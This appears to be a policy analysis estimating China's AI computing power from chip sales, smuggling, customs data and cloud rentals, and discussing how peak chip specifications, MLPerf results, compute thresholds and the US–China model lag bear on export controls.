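The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for chips acquired through 2025. Epoch AI's China category covers private and state-owned companies based there. The Cambricon row is calculated from the company's sales of about 135,000 AI chips, each counted as 0.26 of an H100.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2024 | 180,000 | 130,000–240,000 |
| Huawei, 2025 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 |
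| NVIDIA, official sales since 2022 | 400,000 | – |
| Cambricon, 2024 and 2025 | about 35,000 | – |
| NVIDIA, smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1,600,000 |

Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over 5 per cent of the world total. Adding the central estimate for smuggling raises this to about 1.8 million, or 9 per cent. Smuggling hardly affects the world total, because NVIDIA has already recorded the chips as sales to buyers elsewhere.

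In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken NVIDIA as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Official NVIDIA exports had paused after the US government restricted the H20. But if the central estimate of smuggling is right, China's total stock still included more computing power from NVIDIA chips than from Huawei chips, about 1.06 million H100-equivalents compared with 710,000.

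Analysts disagree about how many chips Huawei makes. For 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 Ascend 910Cs and 152,000 older 910Bs, while the brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department said 200,000 chips in total, though it may have counted only those made entirely within China. Epoch AI relied mostly on SemiAnalysis because its work was more detailed. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, Bernstein's numbers come to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, below the lower end of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval, so the interval is probably too narrow.

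Chip specifications add further uncertainty. Reports on Cambricon's Siyuan 590 give 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 4,493. Compared with the H100's corresponding figures, the chip is equivalent to 0.26, 0.35 or 0.28 of an H100.

China may also have chips that none of these sources cover. Epoch AI believes that the designers it leaves out together account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but even a small share of the world total could add a lot to China's. China's data centres are also harder to count. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters to compare countries and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds, because they included only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

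Even so, Huawei could match NVIDIA only if it were producing many times more than analysts think. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be less than 4 per cent of NVIDIA's, measured by processing power. Without access to foreign memory, that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028.

### Smuggled chips and customs records

Court cases and trade statistics provide some evidence of chip smuggling. A US indictment in 2026 accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending at least $500 million worth of NVIDIA servers to China. In another case, a Singaporean cloud company allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered.

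Customs records provide a separate check, because the exporting and importing countries normally both record a shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At about $35,000 per H100, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 91,000 H100s, about a seventh of the central smuggling estimate. Most of the chips in that estimate must therefore have taken other routes or cost less per unit of processing power.

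The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, made an earlier estimate for 2024 alone (CNAS, 2025). It extrapolated from known cases to a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It calculated that smuggled chips could have provided between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year. Epoch AI's estimate is somewhat higher, though Epoch AI notes that each central figure is within the other's range.

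Customs data can also be used to estimate a total for each country. In October 2026 Epoch AI combined import records with estimates of domestic production and found that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The Chinese share is close to the 9 per cent calculated from ownership and smuggling. The two methods are only partly independent, because Huawei chips sold within China do not appear in customs data and analysts have to estimate them separately in both methods.

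*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a higher total for China of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on the supply of chips. A second analysis worked backwards from how much AI people in China use and reached nearly the same number. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the demand calculation depends heavily on the share of China's chips that are working at any given moment. ChinaTalk assumed 20 per cent but considered anything from 10 to 30 per cent possible. With the same demand, 10 per cent would imply 5.6 million H100-equivalents and 30 per cent would imply 1.9 million.

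### Rented capacity abroad

None of the ownership figures count chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries as Chinese. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. If a US cloud company runs a server in Malaysia for a Chinese customer, the server counts as American in the ownership data and Malaysian in the customs data. It would count as Chinese only in data on users. Epoch AI's users database covers only the five US developers in the table, so it does not show how many chips Chinese companies rent.

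Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* subtracts what US AI developers rent from the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that large US cloud companies own. It estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is unlikely because it assumes that Chinese companies rent a very large share of the remainder, but even the lower figure would add more than a third to the 1.8 million in China. The US government introduced reporting requirements with its November 2026 limit on remote access, and these could narrow the range if officials publish the totals.

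## Why chips with similar specifications deliver different performance

Epoch AI counts Google's TPU v7 (Ironwood) and NVIDIA's B300 as about 2.3 H100s each, because their peak 8-bit rates are nearly the same. In a public training test in November 2026, the B300 did about 25 per cent more work per chip than Ironwood in clusters of one to two thousand chips. The two were about equal in clusters of eight to ten thousand, a change that peak rates alone could not have predicted.

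### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a program achieves. Rearranging the earlier formula for training time gives:

Computation delivered = peak rate per chip × number of chips × time × utilisation

DeepSeek's engineers published enough data to calculate utilisation during V3's training. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that 2,048 H800s processed about 273 billion tokens a day. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to calculate the gradients. The cluster therefore performed about 6 × 37 billion × 273 billion, or 6.1 × 10²², operations a day. At the 16-bit peak of 989.5 trillion operations a second per chip, it could have performed 1.75 × 10²³. Its utilisation was about 35 per cent, and over 54 days it delivered about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

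The true figure is somewhat higher, because the six-operation rule leaves out part of the arithmetic for attention. But DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak is twice as high. Against that peak, the same run had a utilisation of only 17 per cent. A utilisation figure, like a rate of operations, is therefore hard to interpret unless the bit length is given.

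Raising utilisation has the same effect as buying more chips. At 50 per cent of the 16-bit peak, DeepSeek would have finished training in about 38 days. Finishing that quickly at 35 per cent would have required roughly 900 more H800s.

### Training results in MLPerf

The most widely used public tests are the MLPerf benchmarks, managed by the industry consortium MLCommons. Chip makers and cloud companies run the tests on their own machines and submit the results. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLPerf Training measures how fast a system trains a model to a target quality. MLPerf Inference measures how many requests a system can answer and how quickly.

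The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3 from the November 2026 round, MLPerf Training v6.1. Most of the training times come from IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a Chinese news report that combines Google's and NVIDIA's announcements, and one comes from a CoreWeave press release. GB300 is NVIDIA's name for a system built around B300 chips, and Rubin is the next generation. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the training time.

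| Chip | Number of chips | Run by | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 256 | CoreWeave | 17.65 | 75 |
| Rubin | 1,024 | NVIDIA | 4.14 | 71 |
| GB300 | 256 | Google | 31.96 | 136 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | NVIDIA | 8.03 | 137 |
| GB300 | 10,240 | NVIDIA | 1.38 | 236 |
| Ironwood | 2,048 | Google | 5.03 | 172 |
| Ironwood | 4,096 | Google | 2.62 | 179 |
| Ironwood | 8,192 | Google | 1.70 | 232 |

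Google and NVIDIA needed almost the same number of chip-hours on small GB300 clusters, which makes those results more credible. Results for Rubin varied a little more. NVIDIA (2026) claims a scaling efficiency above 97 per cent between 256 and 1,024 Rubin chips, which implies that its 256-chip run took at least 16.1 minutes. CoreWeave's run, also on 256 Rubin chips, took up to 10 per cent longer.

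Large clusters were much less efficient. With ten times as many GB300s, NVIDIA trained the model 5.8 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of 58 per cent. Google advertises 96 per cent efficiency for Ironwood, but only up to 4,096 chips. Doubling the cluster again made training 1.54 times as fast.

Part of this loss comes from the test itself. With more chips, the software usually processes more text between updates to the model, which may then need more text in total to reach the same quality. Starting and stopping also take up a larger share of a two-minute run than of a two-month one. The efficiency of a real training run could therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

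The benefit of a new chip also depends on the model. NVIDIA reports that Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the same number of GB300 chips across the seven tests in the round. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model spread over 1,024 chips. Rubin's NVLink carries 3.6 terabytes a second, twice the rate of the previous generation, which may explain part of that gain. The smallest gains were on reinforcement learning and a recommendation model.

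### Specifications compared with results

The next table compares the ratio of two chips' specifications with the ratio of their measured speeds. The chipmakers or their partners ran all the tests. MLPerf lets them choose among several number formats as long as the model reaches the target, and news reports often omit the format.

| Chips and workload | Format reported | Ratio on paper | Measured ratio |
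|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI325X ÷ NVIDIA H200, fine-tuning a language model | – | 1.32 (TPP) | about 1 |
| AMD MI355X ÷ NVIDIA B200, training language models | 4-bit (AMD) | 1.12 (16-bit rate) | about 0.95 |
| NVIDIA GB300 ÷ Google Ironwood, DeepSeek-V3 | – | about 1 (8-bit rate) | 1.25 |
| NVIDIA GB300 ÷ GB200, training | 4-bit | 1.56 (TPP) | up to 1.6 |

The first row comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, which found that computers with AMD's MI325X matched those with Nvidia's H200 at fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. The MI325X has 32 per cent more TPP and 25 per cent more memory bandwidth, so it delivered about a quarter less for each unit of peak performance. An export limit based on TPP treats the MI325X as the more powerful chip, although it was no faster in this test.

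The evidence for the second row is weaker. The gap of 5 to 6 per cent comes from Digital Applied's *MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a marketing agency's summary of the June 2026 round. The B200 has about the same 16-bit rate as the B300, so the ratio on paper uses the MI355X's 12 per cent lead over the B300 in 16-bit arithmetic. If both figures are right, the MI355X was slightly faster on paper but slightly slower in practice, and the AMD gap was smaller than it had been for the MI325X.

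No chip leads consistently in inference results. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that AMD took first place on the DeepSeek-R1 model in September 2026. AMD had 512 MI355X chips, 1.8 times as many as the 288 in NVIDIA's GB300 and GB200 systems, so its first place is weak evidence of how fast each chip is. On GPT-OSS 120B, the GB300 led among systems of 8 and 72 chips. On the older Llama 2 70B, AMD's platform beat the GB200.

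Huawei is missing from these comparisons, including the list of each maker's largest system in *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026). Published measurements of its CloudMatrix384 system come mainly from Huawei's engineers, who choose the workload and settings. Analysts therefore know Huawei's peak rates much better than the rates its customers achieve.

### Software and compilers

Developers write a model as a list of large operations, and a compiler and libraries turn these into instructions for the chip's thousands of arithmetic units. This software determines how to split each multiplication, which data to keep in the cache, and when to fetch the next piece. If one operation writes its result to memory and the next reads it back, the arithmetic units may have to wait for the data. Good software often merges the two operations so that the result stays on the processor.

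Software improvements can raise performance as much as a new generation of hardware. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* states that software alone raised the GB300's inference throughput by up to 2.7 times between two rounds about seven months apart. The B200's peak 8-bit rate is 2.3 times that of the H100. HardverFokusz.hu reports a further software gain of up to 1.6 times in the next round. These are best cases, and a new chip has more room for improvement than an old one. In training, Schilling puts the gains on unchanged hardware at about 20 per cent for AMD and 20 to 85 per cent for NVIDIA.

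NVIDIA has an advantage in software because most developers already write for its CUDA platform. Gupta and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, does not work with other makers' chips. A company that switches to AMD or Huawei therefore also has to replace and test that part of its code. AMD lists its own training framework, Primus, among the main reasons for its progress in the June 2026 round. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues considered the lack of adequate software the biggest hurdle for Chinese chips, ahead of the hardware.

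Manufacturers can also use software to limit a chip deliberately. NVIDIA's drivers stopped RTX 4090 gaming cards from sending data directly to one another, although the hardware could do it. In 2024 the startup Tiny Corp. published modified drivers that removed the restriction. The cards' TPP did not change, but groups of them became more useful for AI.

### Number formats

A chip reaches its highest rate only in the number formats that its hardware supports, and only if the model still works well in them. For example, the GB300's peak 8-bit rate is about the same as the GB200's, but 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026) reports that the GB300 trained models up to 1.6 times as fast. The report attributes this to NVIDIA's 4-bit format, more memory and a higher power limit. A developer who keeps using 8-bit numbers would benefit only from the extra memory and power.

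Using a smaller number format often reduces accuracy only slightly. Gupta and colleagues cite a test in which converting Llama 3 8B from 16 to 8 bits changed its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by about 0.02 per cent. Training is more sensitive to lower precision than inference, because it makes many tiny adjustments that can be lost to rounding in a coarse format.

Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that chip makers can keep gaining speed by using fewer bits per number. After going from 16 bits to 4, they have few left to remove.

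### Heat and power

A chip's peak rate is calculated at its boost clock, which it may not sustain. When a chip reaches its power or temperature limit, it lowers its clock speed. If a chip with a boost clock of 1.8 gigahertz settles at 1.5 gigahertz under a heavy load, its real maximum is a sixth below its datasheet rate. Two identical chips can run at different speeds because one has better cooling.

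Chipmakers can also make a chip faster by letting it draw more power. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) lists a power rating of 2,300 watts for a Rubin chip, compared with 1,400 for the GB300. A data centre that can supply 10 megawatts to its chips could run about 7,100 GB300s or 4,300 Rubins. If Rubin is 1.5 times as fast, as NVIDIA found for several training tests, the two fleets would do almost the same amount of work.

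### Failures in large clusters

In most large training runs, all the chips have to finish a step before any can start the next, so one slow or broken chip delays the rest. Suppose each chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours, and each failure wastes 15 minutes of the whole cluster's time. A cluster of 1,024 chips has a failure about every 49 hours and loses 0.5 per cent of its time, while a cluster of 16,384 has one about every three hours and loses 8 per cent.

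Operators limit the work lost to failures by saving checkpoints, copies of the training state from which they can resume. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes software that finds slow servers before they delay the others, and a network that routes data around a failed link in milliseconds. MLPerf does not measure how well these methods work over a long period, because a run of a few minutes usually ends before anything breaks.

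### Memory capacity

If a chip has too little memory, the developer must spread the model over more chips, which then spend time exchanging data. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters fills about 10.7 terabytes. Holding it takes at least 112 H20s with 96 gigabytes each or 135 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for activations.

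In full sharding, a common way to divide the training state, each chip stores only a slice of every layer and collects the missing slices from the other chips just before it needs them. This saves a lot of memory but adds traffic at every layer, so utilisation falls if the links between chips are slow.

A developer can also save memory by processing a batch in several small pieces and adding up the gradients before each update. This gives the same result as processing the whole batch at once, but smaller pieces may leave some of the arithmetic units idle. A chip with more memory can process larger pieces, which can keep more of those units busy even if the chip's TPP is no higher.

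### What "Whack-a-Chip" found

Gupta and colleagues used these techniques to argue that export controls on chips do not work. Their November 2024 paper is a case study of Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Tencent had just released. According to its documentation, Tencent trained it on H20s, which needed no licence at the time.

The researchers examined Tencent's published training code, which used 16-bit numbers and full sharding, through Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, in servers of eight chips linked by InfiniBand. Tencent did not need to split its batches, which the researchers attribute to the H20's large memory. They concluded that developers can get around a limit on TPP with more efficient software.

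They also tested whether they could identify the type of chip from the code alone. The code used NCCL, which ruled out AMD, and a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which NVIDIA's chips have supported only since 2020. It also let chips in different servers exchange data directly, a feature that NVIDIA reserves for data-centre products. This left a few candidates, including the A100, H100 and H20, but the code did not show which one Tencent had used. The only evidence that it used H20s is therefore its own statement.

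The paper is good evidence that a company can train a large, competitive model on H20s. It does not show how efficiently, because the researchers did not train a model themselves or report the number of chips, running time or utilisation. Their figure of three-quarters of the H100's performance is based on a news article whose headline puts the H20 28 per cent below the H100. Judging by peak arithmetic and assuming equal utilisation, Tencent would have needed almost seven H20s to match one H100 in training.

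Another weakness of the argument is that American developers can use the same software. If a better library doubles the speed of both an H20 and an H100, Tencent can train a given model sooner, but the ratio between the two chips' speeds stays the same. Software narrows the gap only if it helps the weaker chip more. Mixture-of-experts designs may help the H20 more, since they need a lot of memory for relatively little arithmetic.

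Yan and colleagues later made the missing measurements and found that, in training, the H20 fell even further behind the H800 than expected from its TPP. DeepSeek's work on V3 supports the broader claim that engineers can work around a chip's limits, although the H800 it used had slow links rather than a low TPP. Together, these results suggest that software can make a restricted chip useful for training but does not make up for a large shortfall in processing power.

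### Alternatives to peak figures

Gupta and colleagues proposed that the government set up and regularly update benchmarks for harmful uses of AI, and test how well models trained on limited hardware perform on them. A simpler option would be to replace TPP with a chip's MLPerf score, which would reflect the software, memory and interconnect that TPP leaves out.

One problem is that companies choose which tests to enter. In the April 2026 MLPerf inference round, NVIDIA was the only maker with results for every model. AMD had none for DeepSeek-R1, and Google did not enter its Ironwood chip, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* called the results only partly comparable because each company had picked configurations and scenarios that suited it. MLCommons checks submissions,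 but not every claim companies make about them. For example, CoreWeave's claim that Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 2.7 times as fast as the GB200 carries a note that MLCommons has not verified the comparison.

If a high score made a chip harder to export, companies would also have an incentive to score low. They now spend months tuning their software to get the best result. An exporter could stop tuning, submit a slow result, and let the customer improve the software after delivery.

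A composite index, such as Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, would combine several specifications into one number, but choosing the formula is difficult. The H20 has 0.15 times the H100's processing power and 1.19 times its memory bandwidth. The ordinary average of these two ratios is 0.67, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.42. Neither formula is wrong, but a limit of 0.5 would cover the H20 only under the first. A designer could also get under the limit by cutting whichever specification the customer needs least.

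Qi He (2025), in *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure*, points out that measures of a data centre are hard to combine because engineers and accountants developed them separately, in units that do not convert into one another. For example, an MLPerf score does not measure carbon costs, and a facility's power overhead does not measure how many operations its chips perform per watt. The paper proposes a map of how each measure affects the others, from the electricity grid to the cost of a service. An operator could use the map to find a bottleneck, but a regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give each measure.

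Performance per watt is useful where electricity limits how many chips a company can run, but it is easy to dispute. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Rubin was 95 per cent faster than the GB300 in inference, while Schilling gives NVIDIA's own range of 2.5 to 3.7 times the GB300's performance. Rubin's power rating is 1.64 times as high, so its performance per watt is between 1.2 and 2.3 times the GB300's. A maker can also raise the figure by lowering the clock speed, since power usually falls faster than performance, or by leaving out the power used by cooling and networking.

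An export limit based on performance per watt would also become outdated almost as fast as one based on TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the power consumption of NVIDIA's data-centre chips took about 15 years to double, while their 16-bit rate doubled every 1.43 years. Nearly all of the growth in processing power therefore came from growth in processing power per watt.

### Why regulators use datasheet figures

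An exporter can calculate TPP from a datasheet before it sells any chips, without finished software or a cluster, and anyone else with the same datasheet will get the same answer. A laboratory can then check the claimed figures on a sample of chips. But to repeat the DeepSeek-V3 results in the table above, it would need at least 256 chips, the network between them and a team to tune the software.

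Under a limit based on measured speed, a chip's legal status could also change after delivery. If the GB300 had been just under such a limit when it first appeared, NVIDIA's software updates could have put it far over the limit within months.

The gap between peak and delivered performance matters less for export control than for estimating what a company can do today. Peak performance is the most arithmetic a chip can do per second, and later software improvements cannot raise it. An agency can therefore tell the most a buyer could get from the chip without knowing how skilled the buyer's engineers are.

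## How well chip counts indicate strategic significance

Governments count a country's AI chips because they expect the total to indicate the country's power. The argument is that more chips allow larger training runs, more experiments and more copies of finished models, which lead to more capable AI, and that more capable AI brings economic and military advantage.

### Why computing power is convenient to count

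Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can regulate AI more easily through computing power than through data, algorithms or skilled people. Large data centres are hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, but have no comparable measure of how good a country's researchers are. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

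These advantages have held up unevenly. Production and ownership are still concentrated in a few companies. Detection is difficult, and Epoch AI's survey of data centres, for example, covered less than half of the world's AI computing power. Keeping chips from particular users has proved hardest, because chips are smuggled and, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy.

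All four properties make computing power easy to regulate, but none of them shows that it determines how capable a country's AI is.

### Training computation and capability

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) criticizes rules that single out AI models by the number of operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶. Hooker argues that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and training methods let small models outperform large ones. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

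That comparison overstates the point, because training computation depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, developers of recent open-weight models (which anyone can download) used about 20 times as much text per parameter as a well-known 2022 study recommended. At that ratio, training a model with 8 billion parameters takes as much computation as training one with 36 billion at the recommended ratio.

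Epoch AI publishes estimates of training computation alongside its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It calls the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Country | Released | Training operations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | China | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
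| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained with just over a quarter of the computation used for GPT-4 and scores 22 points higher. It scores about the same as Grok 4, which was trained with 86 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most computation. If the speculative estimates are roughly right, GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the computation, so this was no longer true in 2025. Epoch AI's data contain no estimates for the leading US models of 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the pattern has returned.

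Heim and Koessler accept in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that thresholds are imperfect, but consider them a key tool when regulators combine them with others. They recommend more research on "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training method. If a new method needs a third as many operations for the same result, 10²⁵ operations with it count as 3 × 10²⁵ with the old one. Without an adjustment like this, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

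A newer problem is that developers can improve a trained model's answers by letting it compute for longer. Ord (2025) warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it, although the gains eventually level off. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it originally.

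Ord's objection is much stronger against training thresholds than against chip counts. Longer calculation also needs chips, so a chip count already includes the capacity for it.

### Training runs, experiments and deployment

A single training run can need only a small share of a country's chips. At 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 2,000 H100s could train Kimi K2.5 in about 85 days. China's whole stock, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents if the central estimate of smuggling is right, could in theory do it in a little over two hours. A run of this size depends on whether one developer can get a few thousand well-connected chips. The national total matters more for the largest runs, such as Grok 4, which would have needed 100,000 H100s for almost five months.

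Developers also need chips for experiments, since they try many methods before choosing one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a lack of computing power as a huge handicap in this work. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Chips affect results most directly in deployment. If two countries use the same model and one has eight times as many of the same chips, that country can run about eight times as many copies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A chip count is therefore a better guide to how much AI a country can use than to how good its best model is.

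### China's share and its lag

The United States has about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 per cent. Despite this gap, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the leading model by only seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. US developers made every leading model in that period.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This gap only roughly compares China with the United States, because US companies also publish open models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. But Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

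The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in July 2026 when it tested models on cyberattack tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well on narrow tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind.

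The true lag between open and closed models could be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that testers often run open models through outside companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, criticizes both CAISI and Epoch AI for testing models in simple setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

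scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out another trap. These lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, which can differ from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. If a follower is eight points behind and gains one point a month, it needs eight months, even if the leader covered the same distance in four.

### Why the lag is short

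Part of the answer is arithmetic. When the leaders' computing power grows exponentially, even a large disadvantage corresponds to a fairly short delay:

Lag in years = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, states that the computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If better algorithms also cut the operations needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, and every developer can use them immediately, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If the United States has eight times as much computing power as China (72 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents compared with 1.8 million), the formula gives a lag of about nine months. A twentyfold advantage would give a lag of only about 13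 months.

This calculation is crude because it assumes that developers in both countries use the same share of their chips for training, and it compares current chips with models trained on older ones. But it shows that an average lag of seven months is compatible with computing power being very important.

Algorithmic efficiency shortens the lag in the formula because it reduces the computing power needed to reproduce the leaders' past results. Without the threefold yearly gain, the same eightfold disadvantage would mean a lag of more than 15 months. Followers can also skip experiments that others have shown to fail. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier. Chips therefore affect who gets a capability first more than who has it a year later.

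Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, could shorten the lag further. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that someone prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it works. At 5,000 tokens per answer, 100,000 prompts would yield 500 million tokens, or 0.003 per cent of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3. The follower needs few chips to collect this data because Google's chips generate the answers. It is unclear how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation, but US companies might be able to lengthen the lag by blocking suspicious accounts, even if chip counts stayed the same.

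Rented chips also help. Gupta and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that iFlytek and SenseTime, both under US sanctions, used A100s through the cloud company AI-Galaxy. The National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as US controls on China tightened. But the lower estimate of what Chinese companies rent from US clouds, 670,000 H100-equivalents, would shorten the lag in the formula by only one to two months. Rentals would have to reach several million H100-equivalents to explain much more than that.

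A country can also make up for a small total by concentrating its chips in a few companies. China's 1.8 million H100-equivalents are about as many as OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so a single Chinese developer with all of them could have matched OpenAI, but no Chinese developer has close to that many. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, spent less than a tenth as much as Anthropic on computing power in 2025. The formula would put a developer with a tenfold disadvantage about ten months behind, yet its GLM-5.2 model trailed Anthropic's models by only 4 to 7 months on AISI's tests. Concentration cannot explain why the gap was smaller than the formula predicts, but it might be due to distillation, unusually efficient methods or rented chips missing from the spending figures.

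### Economic advantage

A lag of a few months matters little for routine work. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says that cheaper models, which can cost up to 50 times less, are good enough for many everyday tasks. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, so its benefits aren't limited to the developer's country.

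The lag matters more when a new model is the first that can do a valuable job. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 for economically valuable work, while newer Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue. Anthropic earned much of that revenue before the Chinese models could compete. It also needed enough chips to serve its customers, so a lead in models is worth less to a company that cannot deploy them widely.

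### Weapons, intelligence and cyber operations

Many military uses of AI need only small chips. A drone that recognizes vehicles or a sensor that filters out noise has to work on little power, often without a connection to a data centre. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone, which can search for targets by itself, contained a module from NVIDIA's Jetson Orin series. NVIDIA advertises the fastest module in that series at 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. Without sparsity the rate is half that, which gives a TPP of about 1,100, too low for any of the US limits on single chips to apply.

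Ten thousand drones with that module would have the same total TPP as about 700 H100s, but estimates of data-centre chips would leave the modules out. Training the drone's model does require data-centre chips, but usually far fewer than training a large language model. A count of China's or Russia's data-centre chips is therefore a poor guide to how many AI-guided weapons it can field. The supply of airframes, explosives, cameras and small processors matters much more.

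Intelligence agencies are more likely to need data centres because they have so much material to process. The best-known case is Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. Sastry and colleagues mention it because protests by Google's employees led the company to give up its contract. Even so, an agency may not need many chips. Suppose it wants a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's V3, to read ten billion messages a day at 100 tokens each. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 7.4 × 10²² operations a day, which about 2,200 H100s could perform at 40 per cent utilisation. Their total TPP would be nearly three times the November 2026 limit on remote access, but the chips would make up only about 0.1 per cent of China's stock.

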